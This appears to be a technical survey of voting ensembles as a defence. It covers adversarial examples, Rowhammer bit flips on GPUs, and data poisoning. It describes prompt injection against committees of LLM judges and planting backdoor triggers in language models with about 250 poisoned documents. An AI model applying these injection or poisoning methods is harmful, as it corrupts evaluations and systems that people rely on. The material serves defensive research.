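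Models that agree more often when both are wrong don't necessarily share more mistakes, because they may both be wrong less often. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 15% of inputs and choose the same wrong class in 40% of those cases. They share a wrong answer on 6% of all inputs. Two stronger models that are both wrong on only 7% of inputs, but choose the same wrong class in 75% of those cases, share a wrong answer on 5.25% of all inputs, so they are the safer pair.

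The claim is therefore well supported for language models answering multiple-choice questions, but the reason it holds is uncertain. Neither image study tested the claim. It gives designers little reason to prefer weak ensemble members, but they can't safely assume that better models will fail more independently.

### What can a designer do to reduce overlap?

For image models, the evidence best supports using members of different designs. This gave the highest coverage in both of the experiments described above, although one used small networks and the other only simulated scenes. To choose a third member, Nagao and Machida recommend the model with the lowest certainty when paired with each of the first two. When the first two were FCOS and SSD, this rule selected RT-DETR, which gave the highest coverage of the five candidates. However, the rule needs a minimum accuracy, because a model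 that is always wrong has a certainty of zero with every partner and would always be chosen.

Extra cameras brought a smaller gain, and a simple vote among them made detection worse. They may still be worth having because a second camera can keep working when mud covers the first. No change of model can provide that benefit, and clean simulated images don't show it.

Buying an ensemble's models from different companies is easy, but it doesn't reliably prevent shared mistakes. Ghanem points out that different vendors' models may have learned from much of the same public data, and that two models may have been built from the same earlier model. In Kim and colleagues' regressions, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often, so most of the similarity remains when the companies differ. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the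 same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two, so a buyer comparing product descriptions would have had no warning.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an error correlation of 0.77 between the forecasts of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events. By the formula, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro contrasts this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but the figure for the models probably overstates how alike they are. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who independently answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they shared no mistaken belief.

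Language models offer some options that image classifiers lack. Begin and colleagues compared four families of small models and found a correlation of 0.40 between families and 0.68 within them. Ten models with a correlation of 0.40 are worth about 2.2 independent ones, compared with 1.4 at a correlation of 0.68. Giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a measurable loss of accuracy. More randomness in word choice also helped up to a point, but the highest setting reduced accuracy from about 70% to 62% as it lowered the correlation to 0.21.

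Begin and colleagues trace much of the similarity between copies to preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people or other models rate highly. For one 70-billion-parameter model, this step raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. It also raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, so leaving it out to gain diversity would make the copies considerably less accurate. All these results come from two-answer questions, many written to expose common misconceptions, which may make shared errors more frequent than usual.

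Designers can also select members by how they behave instead of where they came from. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their models and replaced at most two with models ranked 15th or lower. The best replacements raised one measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The strong models they removed had mostly duplicated one another. A search through many combinations will find some that do well by luck, so an accuracy gain this small needs checking on fresh data.

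In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict shared failures without using any questions from the task. They had no access to training records, so they used only the models' outputs to infer how similarly two models produce text. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' answers compressed together than separately. They then subtracted the part that text length and character frequencies would explain. The remainder reflects similarities in how the two models order and structure their text.

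On all ten benchmarks Tieman and Markou tried, pairs of models that differed more on this measure gave the same wrong answer less often, but the link was modest (average correlation −0.22). They then used the measure to pick ensembles of five models. Under majority vote, these gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other ensembles of similar ability. Right answers rose from 71.6 to 72.4. Picking models whose answers differed in meaning helped less. The method needs long passages of text, so it doesn't work on a classifier that outputs only the name of a road sign.

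For such a classifier, the most direct way to measure overlap is to count the designer's own test images that two members both get wrong. If each member is wrong on 5% of 10,000 images, two independent members should both be wrong on about 25, while two that share half their errors would both be wrong on 250. The count becomes less informative as the members improve. Two members that are wrong on 0.1% of those images make ten mistakes each, too few to show whether their overlap is 20% or 60%. Measuring it then requires a much larger test set, or one with many more of the signs that the members are likely to misread, such as those that are dirty, damaged or obscured by fog.

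## Does voting stop an input built to fool several models at once?

Tests on ordinary images measure how often members fail together by accident, but an attacker can look for an image that makes them fail together. All members receive the same altered picture of the sign, so one image can produce a wrong majority even when no member is corrupted. If one of three members is already hostile, the image has to fool only one of the other two.

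He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, define an adversarial example as an input that the model gets wrong even though it is close to one the model classifies correctly. For images, "close" often means that no colour value in any pixel changes by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice. Researchers compare defences by their robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the limit. This figure can look too high if the attack used to measure it is weak. He and colleagues call an attacker static if it uses a standard method and knows nothing of the defence, and adaptive if it knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it.

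### Why does an image that fools one model fool others?

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools models it wasn't built for. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, note that adversarial examples transfer surprisingly often between models of different design, but don't fool people to a comparable degree. They suspect that labelled images teach a model only roughly how people recognise things, which leaves small mismatches an attacker can exploit. Models trained on similar images would then tend to have similar mismatches.

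Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, measured the similarity directly. They treated each alteration as a direction in which the attack pushes an image, and compared the directions that the same attack found for two different models using their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Pairs of models trained by the same method averaged between 0.24 and 0.51, and pairs trained by different methods between 0.20 and 0.44. Each CIFAR-10 photograph contains 3,072 colour values, and two random directions among that many typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even the least similar pair had far more in common than chance would explain.

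Estimates of how often attacks transfer vary widely. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) estimates that the best transfer attacks succeed less than half the time, because the model the attacker practises on has to resemble the target closely. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) reports that images altered against two models at once fooled seven other models, all with some defence, 84% of the time on average. If three models in a voting ensemble each classified 16% of such images correctly, the majority would be correct on at most 24% of them, because a correct majority needs at least two correct votes.

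Attackers can use model diversity too. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Yao and colleagues that attacks transfer better when the attacker develops them on a diverse set of models.

### Early ensemble defences

He and colleagues asked whether several weak defences combine into a strong one. One defence they tested, feature squeezing, runs the same classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. It rejects the image if the three outputs differ too much. The method is close to Machida's input diversity. Its designers reported that it distinguished altered images from unaltered ones with 99.74% accuracy, but they had tested it against a static attacker.

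An adaptive attacker did far better. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues defeated each kind of squeezing on every image they tried. Colour reduction forced them to make changes about four times as large, though still too small to see, and smoothing didn't force larger changes. Combining the two was not much stronger than colour reduction alone. They also combined three detectors that other researchers had designed independently, and fooling all three required barely larger changes than fooling the strongest one.

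Verma and Swami trained the members to differ by giving each one a different way of splitting CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups. The voter chose the class whose expected pattern of answers best matched the members' actual answers, so a few wrong answers should not have changed the result. Verma and Swami reported a robust accuracy of 57%. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, an attack adapted to this defense cut that to below 5%.

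The first figure was so high because of gradient masking. Most attacks use the model's gradient to work out which small changes to the pixels would push its output most towards a wrong answer. The ensemble's code combined the members' outputs in a way that made the gradient numerically unreliable, so the standard attack couldn't find the images that would fool the ensemble, even though they still existed.

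A second design, by Pang and colleagues, trained its members to spread their probabilities differently over the wrong classes. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concluded that it was not robust either. Several of the attacks in the original tests stopped after only ten steps, probably too early to find the most damaging alterations.

### A hard vote among hardened models

Devvrit and colleagues started with members that could already resist some attacks because each had gone through adversarial training, which adds altered images with the right labels to the training data. The three members used different versions of this training, and their robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 were 46.9%, 54.1% and 54.9%. A hard vote among them reached 57.3%. Three members all trained with the version that scored 54.1% reached only 54.9% together.

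Adding the members' raw scores gave 51.9%, worse than the best member alone. On the images that this sum misclassified, the two stronger members were still right about two thirds of the time, but the weakest was right only 48.8% of the time, and its scores often determined the total.

The improvement over the best member was about 2.5 percentage points, and little more was possible with members this weak. The formula for three unequal members predicts that the vote would fail on 47% of images if the attacker's successes against the members were independent. It failed on 43%. The vote probably did better than predicted because each member's failure rate was measured on images altered for that member alone, whereas fooling the vote requires one image that fools two members. The best trio from a pool of seven hardened models reached 59.8%, compared with 57.6% for the best model in the pool.

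Devvrit and colleagues also designed attacks for the hard vote, which has no gradient for an attack to follow because its result changes in jumps. Their strongest attack focused on whichever correct member was closest to failing. It reduced the first trio's robust accuracy to 57.3%, compared with 65.2% when the same attack targeted the sum of the scores. A better attack could reduce accuracy further, but they did at least test the defence against attackers who knew how it worked.

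### Did later ensembles do better?

Fort and Lakshminarayanan built an ensemble inside a single network. The network receives an image at four resolutions with random noise added, and several of its layers each classify it. A voting rule called CrossMax limits the influence of any one overconfident answer. They reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, without adversarial training. With it, the figures rose to 78% and 51%.

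Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence from its published code. It kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under a standard set of attacks, but only 11% and 14% under attacks adapted to it. The random noise and CrossMax had both hidden the gradient that the standard attacks follow. Images built to fool a version that averaged the answers also fooled the version with CrossMax.

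A simple check could have exposed the problem earlier. Zhang and colleagues modified the model so that every test image had a damaging alteration nearby, but the original attack found one only 60% of the time. Fort discovered an error in the first version of their own evaluation, which had allowed changes up to ten times the limit. The corrected results come from 100 test images and don't cover the version with adversarial training, whose code was not public.

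The table compares the three defences on CIFAR-10, with a limit of about 8 out of 255 in each case.

| Defence | Robust accuracy, standard attack | Robust accuracy, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Members trained on different groupings of classes | 57% | Below 5% |
| Layers of one network, combined by CrossMax | 62% | 11% |
| Hard vote among three hardened members | 65% | 57% |

The defence that lost least had individually hardened members. The other two relied on combining weak parts, which an attacker could get around.

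Two papers from 2026 support the same conclusion. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* studied models that detect intrusions into computer networks. Transferred attacks got past a hard vote 60% of the time, a soft vote 55%, and a model trained to combine the members' outputs 52%. *CEAR* combines training for diversity with methods that smooth each member's responses. Attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 46% of the time against it and 60% against an earlier ensemble. But those attacks altered images to fool one member at a time, which is easier to withstand than an attack on all of them together.

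Hsu and colleagues found a different use for diverse models of similar accuracy. An operator who notices an attack fooling one model can switch to another that resists it. This protects the system only after someone notices the attack, whereas a vote has to stop the attack the first time it is used.

### When is the vote provably stable?

Some methods can produce a certificate, which is a proof that no alteration within a given limit will change a model's answer on a particular image. If more than half of the members have certificates for the same class, no alteration within that limit can change the vote, because the remaining members can't outvote them.

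Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove a slightly more general rule in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*. The winning class needs more certified votes than any rival's certified votes plus all the uncertified votes. It then still leads even if an alteration moves every uncertified vote to the strongest rival. For example, if seven members cast three certified votes for 20, one certified vote for each of three other classes, and one uncertified vote, the alteration can give a rival at most two votes, so 20 still wins.

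This holds however similar the members are and however clever the attack is. The proof assumes that the members are intact, but a designer can extend it to cover hostile ones. Any certificate might come from a hostile member and be worthless, so the winning class needs more than n/2 + f certified votes, where n is the number of members and f is the number of hostile ones. With one hostile member, that means all three votes in an ensemble of three, or four votes in an ensemble of five. The result then withstands the hostile member and the altered image together.

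A certificate guarantees only that changes within the limit won't alter the answer, and that answer may be wrong. It doesn't cover a sticker on a road sign, which changes some pixels by much more than 8 out of 255. Certificates can be hard to obtain even for small changes. The best single network that Mangal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 was both right and certified on 46% of photographs with a limit of 2 out of 255, and on 21% with a limit of 8. They used a training method from 2018, so newer networks may do better.

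Voting can increase this share in principle. If three members are each right and certified on 50 of 100 images, they have 150 certificates between them. Each image needs two, so the vote can be certified on up to 75 images if exactly two members cover each one. Mangal and colleagues saw no such gain in practice. Three networks that differed only in the randomness of their training covered mostly the same images, and the vote reached 43% where the best network reached 46%. In another set of seven networks, for handwritten digits, each later network trained only on images that the earlier ones couldn't certify. The networks therefore covered few of the same images, and an equal vote was right and certified on only 9% of digits, compared with 95% for the best network.

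### How a cascade loses the guarantee

That last set of networks came from a cascade, which combines members without a vote. The system runs them in a fixed order and accepts the first answer that comes with a certificate. Mangal and colleagues showed that the combined certificate can be false even when every member's certificate is true. A cascade still looks safe because every accepted answer has a proof behind it, and more images appear to be certified.

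Suppose a cascade has two members and receives a photograph of a "Speed Limit 20" sign. The first member has no certificate for this photograph, so the system uses the second, which outputs 20 with a certificate. An attacker then alters the photograph slightly, within the limit. The first member now outputs 70 with a certificate, so the system accepts 70 and never uses the second member. The second member would still have output 20, as its certificate guaranteed, but the certificate did not guarantee that the system would use that output.

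In one test on handwritten digits, the cascade gave a correct, certified answer on 96.3% of images. Mangal and colleagues found alterations that changed the answer on 88.7% of those images, leaving 11.2% of the test set where the correct answer withstood the attack. The best member alone was correct and certified on 95.5% of images, so using the cascade lost most of the protection that this model already provided.

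The damage was smaller on photographs, where one cascade's claimed 56.7% fell to 50.1%. Mangal and colleagues write that the attacked cascade almost always did worse than the certified share of the best single model, but it did so in only seven of their 15 tests. In the other eight, the cascade kept more right answers than the best single model could certify. A stronger attack might have made some of those answers wrong, whereas the single model's certified answers were safe from any attack within the limit.

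### Committees of language models

Language models that grade or compare texts, often called judges, face a similar attack, in which someone plants an instruction in the text that every judge on the committee reads. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, counted how often planted text changed a judge's verdict or moved its score by at least two points.

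| Judge or committee | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B alone | 73.8% |
| GPT-4 alone | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus alone | 42.9% |
| Three different models | 39.4% |
| Five different models | 26.8% |
| Seven different models | 19.3% |

The fall from 73.8% to 19.3% that Maloyan emphasises compares the weakest judge with the largest committee. A committee of three was barely better than Claude 3 Opus alone, a difference well within the margin of error of about seven points. The committee of seven was clearly better than any single judge. Committees of models from the same family gained much less in preliminary tests, for which Maloyan gives no figures.

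Condorcet's theorem can't explain the improvement, because the attack fooled the open models on the committees more than half the time. Maloyan suggests that text tailored to one model works less well on others. Such text transferred between open models 50% to 63% of the time. If this explains the improvement, an attacker who can practise on the whole committee should succeed more often, as attackers did against image ensembles.

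GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are old models, and newer judges may react quite differently. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a planted note raised the accuracy of Claude Haiku from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because the model treated the note as evidence against the text. The same kind of note fooled the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B 77.3% of the time. Small judges seem to share this weakness, so a committee of them might be less safe than one strong judge.

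### When do different sensors help?

An altered input reaches every member only if they all depend on the same measurement. A designer can try to prevent this by giving each member its own sensor, but whether that works depends on where the attacker makes the change.

If the attacker tampers with the signal from one camera, the member that uses a second camera still gets a clean image and can vote correctly. But if the attacker puts a sticker on the sign, both cameras photograph it. A different viewing angle may weaken the attack, but a designer can't rely on that. He and colleagues cite earlier work in which altered images still fooled a model after being photographed. Extra copies of one camera's image offer even less protection. Feature squeezing compared three versions of the same picture, and an adaptive attacker found alterations that survived in all of them.

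A sensor that measures something else gives better protection. Radar doesn't respond to the colour of a vehicle's paint, so a pattern that hides the vehicle from a camera won't necessarily hide it from radar. But the second sensor must be able to do the job by itself, and radar can't read the number on a speed-limit sign. To check the number, the car could compare the camera's reading with a digital map, which a sticker can't change but which may be out of date.

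The number of votes per sensor also matters. If two members use the camera and one uses radar, an image that fools both camera members lets them outvote the radar member. The designer can give each of the three members a different kind of sensor, or have the voter abstain whenever the camera and the radar disagree.

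## Which kinds of tampering reach one member, and which reach them all?

An altered image reaches every member because they all classify the same picture. Tampering with the models can also reach every member if it affects something they share. Three models may run on the same graphics processor, be built from the same downloaded base model or be trained on the same labelled images. A fault in any of these can become a common-cause failure that voting cannot correct.

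| Where the tampering happens | Members it reaches | What would confine it to one member |
|---|---|---|
| One stored weight | The member that uses the weight | Nothing more needed |
| One supplier's finished model | The member from that supplier | Nothing more needed, if the models stay separate |
| A base model | Every member adapted from it | A different base model for each member |
| Training data | Every member that learned from the altered items | Separate data for each member |
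| A labelling contractor | Every member that learned from that contractor's labels | A different contractor for each member |
| A software framework | Every member that runs in it | Different frameworks |
| A processor | Every member that runs on it | A separate processor for each member |

### One flipped bit

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, ruined image classifiers by changing a single bit in a graphics card's memory. They used Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips in which heavy use of some cells disturbs the charge in neighbouring cells. The attacker needs only permission to run ordinary programs on the same card as the victim, and some cloud services give their customers that permission.

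Researchers found eight bits that they could flip on an NVIDIA A6000 card. They tried four of these on five networks, including AlexNet and VGG16, two of the three networks that Gao and colleagues combined to read road signs. Two of the four bits ruined every network's accuracy. In the worst case, ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell from 80.26% to 0.02%. The other two bits changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points in every network.

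The effect depends on which part of a number the bit is in. These networks stored their weights as 16-bit numbers, and both harmful bits were the top bit of a weight's exponent. Switching that bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655.

A network damaged like this is about as accurate as random guessing among 1,000 classes, so it is closer to a guessing member than to a hostile one. In a hard vote, two healthy members that agree will outvote it. A soft vote is riskier, because an enormous weight may also make the network very confident.

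One flip changes one weight in one member, but an attacker who can cause one flip may be able to cause more. Fifty attempts took about half an hour per network, and on average eight were enough to destroy nearly all of a network's accuracy. An attacker might therefore be able to disable a second member on the same card soon after the first.

The attack also relied on the predictable way PyTorch's memory manager reuses memory, and all five networks ran in PyTorch. Networks with 32-bit weights escaped serious damage because none of the bits the attack could flip were at the top of the exponent, although Lin and colleagues expect that a longer search would find some that are. Using different frameworks and number formats might therefore keep one attack from working on every member, but the study didn't test this on an ensemble.

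### When the members share a processor

Error-correcting memory repairs any single flipped bit. It would have stopped the 2025 attack, but it slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards with error correction off, compared with 16 in the earlier attack. Error correction is no longer enough against that many flips, because some fall so close together that it cannot repair them.

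On an A6000 GPU with error correction on, the new attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stops every program on the card, so three ensemble members running there would all stop at once. The programs stay down until somebody resets the card, which can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud system.

The researchers also used these errors to gain full control of the computer from an ordinary user account. An attacker with that control can alter every member on the machine, and the voter too if it runs there.

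Both attacks require the attacker's program to run on the same card as the members. That is realistic in a shared data centre, but less so in a car whose computer runs only software the maker has approved. In the 2025 study, Lin and colleagues found no flips on two other NVIDIA cards. They also noted that dividing the card's memory between its users, or giving each user a whole card, would have blocked their attack on another user's model.

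### One supplier's model, or one base model

A carmaker that buys three models from three suppliers can hope that a backdoor in one of them stays there. This works only if the models remain separate. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, study model merging, in which a developer saves computing by combining the weights of several models into one. The models all start from the same base, and the merged weights are

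base weights + λ₁ × (supplier 1's changes) + λ₂ × (supplier 2's changes) + …

where each λ sets how much of a supplier's changes to include. If supplier 2's changes contain a backdoor, λ₂ times the backdoor goes into the only model there is, and no healthy model remains to outvote it. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier attacks in which one tampered contribution was enough, although the attacker had no access to the merging process. A voting ensemble needs more computing than a merged model, but it keeps the tampered weights apart from the others.

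Voting doesn't help if the suppliers' models inherited the backdoor from a common base model. People download models from open platforms, adapt them and upload the results for others to reuse, so two suppliers may be selling descendants of the same tampered model without knowing it.

### 250 poisoned documents

Members of different sizes and designs can still share training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on ordinary text plus 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 documents but not with 100.

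The 250 poisoned documents were about equally effective on the largest and smallest models. They made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, and the smallest model had learned from less than a twentieth as much text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

All four members of an ensemble of these models would have had the same backdoor and the same trigger. The gibberish it produces differs from one model to the next, but if the backdoor had targeted a particular class, all four models would have voted for the same wrong class. Repeating the training with different random choices didn't prevent the attack, which succeeded in all three runs that Souly and colleagues made for each model size.

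They found the same pattern when they poisoned the much smaller datasets that developers use to fine-tune a model, or adapt it to a particular job. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infiltrate one, although they say its feasibility is less well studied.

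Further training does not quickly remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues poisoned a model with 6.9 billion weights until it responded to the trigger almost every time, then trained it on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text. A member adapted from a tampered base model may therefore keep the backdoor, though adapting a model to a new task differs somewhat from continuing its original training.

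### Splitting the data so that each item reaches one member

A designer can limit the reach of poisoned data by training no two members on the same item. In Deep Partition Aggregation, Levine and Feizi split the training data into separate parts, train one member on each and take a hard vote.

Each captured member can cut the winner's lead by at most two votes. If "20" leads "70" by 17 votes, it still leads by one after eight members are captured. Each training item is in only one part of the data, so a poisoned item can capture at most one member, and no eight poisoned items can change the result.

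With a lead of 16 votes, capturing eight members produces a tie, which Levine and Feizi give to whichever class comes first in the class numbering. The result therefore withstands eight poisoned items if 20 comes first, but only seven if 70 does.

The proof also depends on how the designer assigns images to parts. If the designer dealt them out in order, one extra image at the start would move all the later ones to different parts. Levine and Feizi calculate each image's part from the image itself, for example from the sum of its pixel values, so adding or removing one image doesn't move the others. The designer must also make training repeatable by fixing the order of the images and all random choices in advance.

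Altering an image counts as two changes because it removes one image and adds another, which may land in a different part. A guarantee against eight changes therefore covers only four altered images. The guarantee holds even if a single bad item gives the attacker complete control of a member and the attacker can choose which parts to poison.

The last column of the table gives the number of added or removed images that the vote can withstand and still be right on half of the test images.

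| Task | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one member | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| German road signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German road signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

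A large vote can be accurate even when its members are weak. With the digit training set split into 3,000 parts, each member learned from about two examples of each digit and was right only half the time, yet the vote was right 93.4% of the time. For road signs, going from 50 parts to 100 doubled the largest possible lead, but the members became so inaccurate that the typical lead shrank, and the guarantee fell from 20 changes to four. Even the guarantee of 20 changes covers only about one in 2,000 of the training images.

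### Bagging and run-off elections

Bagging, an older way of building ensembles, trains each member on its own random sample of the data, so one item can reach several members. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) trained 1,000 members on samples of 100 digits each from MNIST's 60,000, so each digit reached 1.7 members on average.

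If an attacker alters 100 of the 60,000 digits, a random sample of 100 contains none of them about 85% of the time. The attacker can therefore corrupt about 15% of the members that random sampling could produce. The result is safe if the leading class is ahead by more than twice that share, or about 31 percentage points. This guarantee is statistical because nobody can train a member on every possible sample, so Jia and colleagues estimated the lead from 1,000 samples.

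Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, replaced the random sampling with a fixed rule that controls how many members one item can reach. They also calculated how many results a single poisoned dataset can change at once. By contrast, Levine and Feizi's figures assume the attacker can poison the data afresh for each test image, which no real attacker could do.

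*Run-Off Election* changes the vote instead of the data. In the first round, each member votes for a class. In the second, every member votes for whichever of the two leading classes it scored higher. Suppose that among eleven members, 20 gets five votes, 70 gets four, and 50 and 30 get one each. One captured member could overturn a plain vote by switching from 20 to 70. But if the two members that chose 50 and 30 both prefer 20 to 70, 20 wins the second round seven to four without the switch and six to five with it.

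The attacker also gains new options, such as getting 20 eliminated in the first round or helping a third class reach the second round. The guarantee therefore has to cover both rounds, and the number of poisoned items it allows is the smaller of the two rounds' results. The table compares certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote provably gets right after any attack of the stated size. The digit ensembles with separate or overlapping parts are based on 1,200 parts, and the road-sign ones on 50.

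| Method | Digits, 100 changes | Digits, 400 changes | Road signs, 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts, plain vote (Levine and Feizi) | – | Over 50% | About 50% |
| Overlapping parts, plain vote | 92.8% | 62.4% | 47.5% |
| Overlapping parts, run-off | 92.8% | 65.3% | 50.3% |
| Separate parts, run-off, 16 networks averaged in each member | 92.7% | 69.7% | 58.0% |
| Bagging (Jia and colleagues) | 91.1% | – | – |

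The overlapping parts come from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, which uses each item in several members according to a fixed pattern. This requires many more members, so training on photographs with 250 parts took about 47 hours, compared with three for separate parts. On the same separate parts, a run-off beat a plain vote by at most three to five percentage points, so the large lead in the road-sign column is partly due to the extra networks. The first and last rows come from other experiments with their own training methods, so small differences from those rows mean little.

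The methods count changes differently, so bagging's slightly worse results here are not directly comparable with the others. An altered digit counts as one change for bagging and two for methods that use separate parts. Against 100 altered digits, bagging is certified on 91.1%, compared with 88.4% for the last of the run-off ensembles.

### What does a small ensemble gain?

These ensembles have between 50 and many thousands of members. With three members, the largest possible lead is three votes, so the guarantee covers at most one added or removed image. With five members, it covers at most two. To cover 250 poisoned items, the number that worked against the language models, the guarantee would need a lead of at least 500 votes and therefore at least 500 members.

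The guarantee is this small partly because it assumes that one bad item is enough to capture a member. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many wrong labels each member can withstand. Suppose five members all vote for 20, and it takes 50 flipped labels to make any one of them vote for 70. The attacker needs three members, or 150 flipped labels, so the result withstands 149 flips instead of two. On CIFAR-10, ten members analysed this way withstood up to 26.5% more flipped labels than 1,000 members analysed under the old assumption. The calculation covers only flipped labels and is exact only for networks of unlimited width, but it suggests that a designer may not need hundreds of members.

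Splitting the data can also help where no guarantee applies. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an ensemble of 20 copies of a small language model, each fine-tuned on its own part of a dataset of preferred answers, which voted on each word or word fragment. The attack poisoned 10% of the data to make the model bring up a chosen subject in its answers. For one subject, it succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.49% of the time against the ensemble. For another, the rate fell from 24.3% to 1.56%.

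If the poisoned items were spread evenly, they made up a tenth of every member's data, far more than any guarantee for 20 members could cover. But each member saw only a twentieth as many poisoned items as the single model, and the number of items mattered most in Souly and colleagues' experiments. By the same reasoning, spreading 250 poisoned documents over 20 members would leave about 12 for each, well below the 100 that failed.

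In *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022) tested ensembles of up to 21 random forests on two-class tabular data. They assumed an unsophisticated attacker who changes random entries or flips random labels. Flipped labels significantly damaged a single forest, while the other changes had almost no effect. Even the smallest ensemble protected against flipped labels.

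The partition guarantee explains little of this protection. Anisetti and colleagues assigned each row to a forest by its entries and ignored its label, so one flipped label reaches only one forest. But a vote among 21 forests can be guaranteed against at most ten flips, and flipping a percentage of all labels will normally reach every forest. The vote probably helped because random flips led different forests to make different mistakes, as in Chan and colleagues' tests with random wrong labels. The design also redistributes rows among the forests to even out their shares. An added row can then move other rows to a different forest, so the proof doesn't cover added rows.

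Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, questioned whether poisoned rows should be spread evenly across the members. With five members and 100 poisoned rows, even spreading gives each member about 20, whereas putting all 100 into one member would leave the other four clean. Their method estimates how likely each row is to be poisoned and uses the estimate to decide which member trains on it. It keeps every row, because a filter would also remove good ones.

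In tests with flipped labels, this method protected the vote better than existing ensemble methods, even with a moderate number of members, if the training set was already robust enough. But the simulated attackers did not adapt to the defence. The estimate for one row also depends on the rest of the data. A poisoned row can therefore change which members receive other rows, so Levine and Feizi's proof no longer applies.

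### When one source supplies many items

A corrupt labelling contractor may have labelled thousands of images, so counting malicious contributors describes the threat better than counting poisoned items. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) takes this approach to federated learning, in which many devices or organisations train a model together while each keeps its own data. Cao and colleagues divided MNIST among 1,000 simulated contributors, trained 500 models with ten randomly chosen contributors each, and had the models vote. With 20 malicious contributors, the vote was certified correct on 88% of test digits, whatever those 20 did.

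About 18% of all possible groups of ten include at least one of the 20 malicious contributors. The attacker can corrupt only those groups, so the result is safe if the leading class is ahead by more than about 37 percentage points. Splitting the data by item would not have worked, because the 20 contributors hold about 1,200 of the 60,000 digits. Scattered at random over 1,200 parts, those digits would reach about 63% of the members, a majority.

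A carmaker with a three-member ensemble could apply the same idea by having three contractors label separate sets of images, one for each member. A corrupt contractor could then control only one of the three members, no matter how many labels were wrong. For a small ensemble, this guarantee is much more useful than protection against a single bad image.

### The price in accuracy

Each member then learns from only a third of the data. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) measured how much this hurts performance on a difficult task, using 1.28 million ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

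| Parts | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 35.9% | 32.9% |
| 7 | 26.0% | 18.6% |
| 16 | 18.3% | 10.9% |

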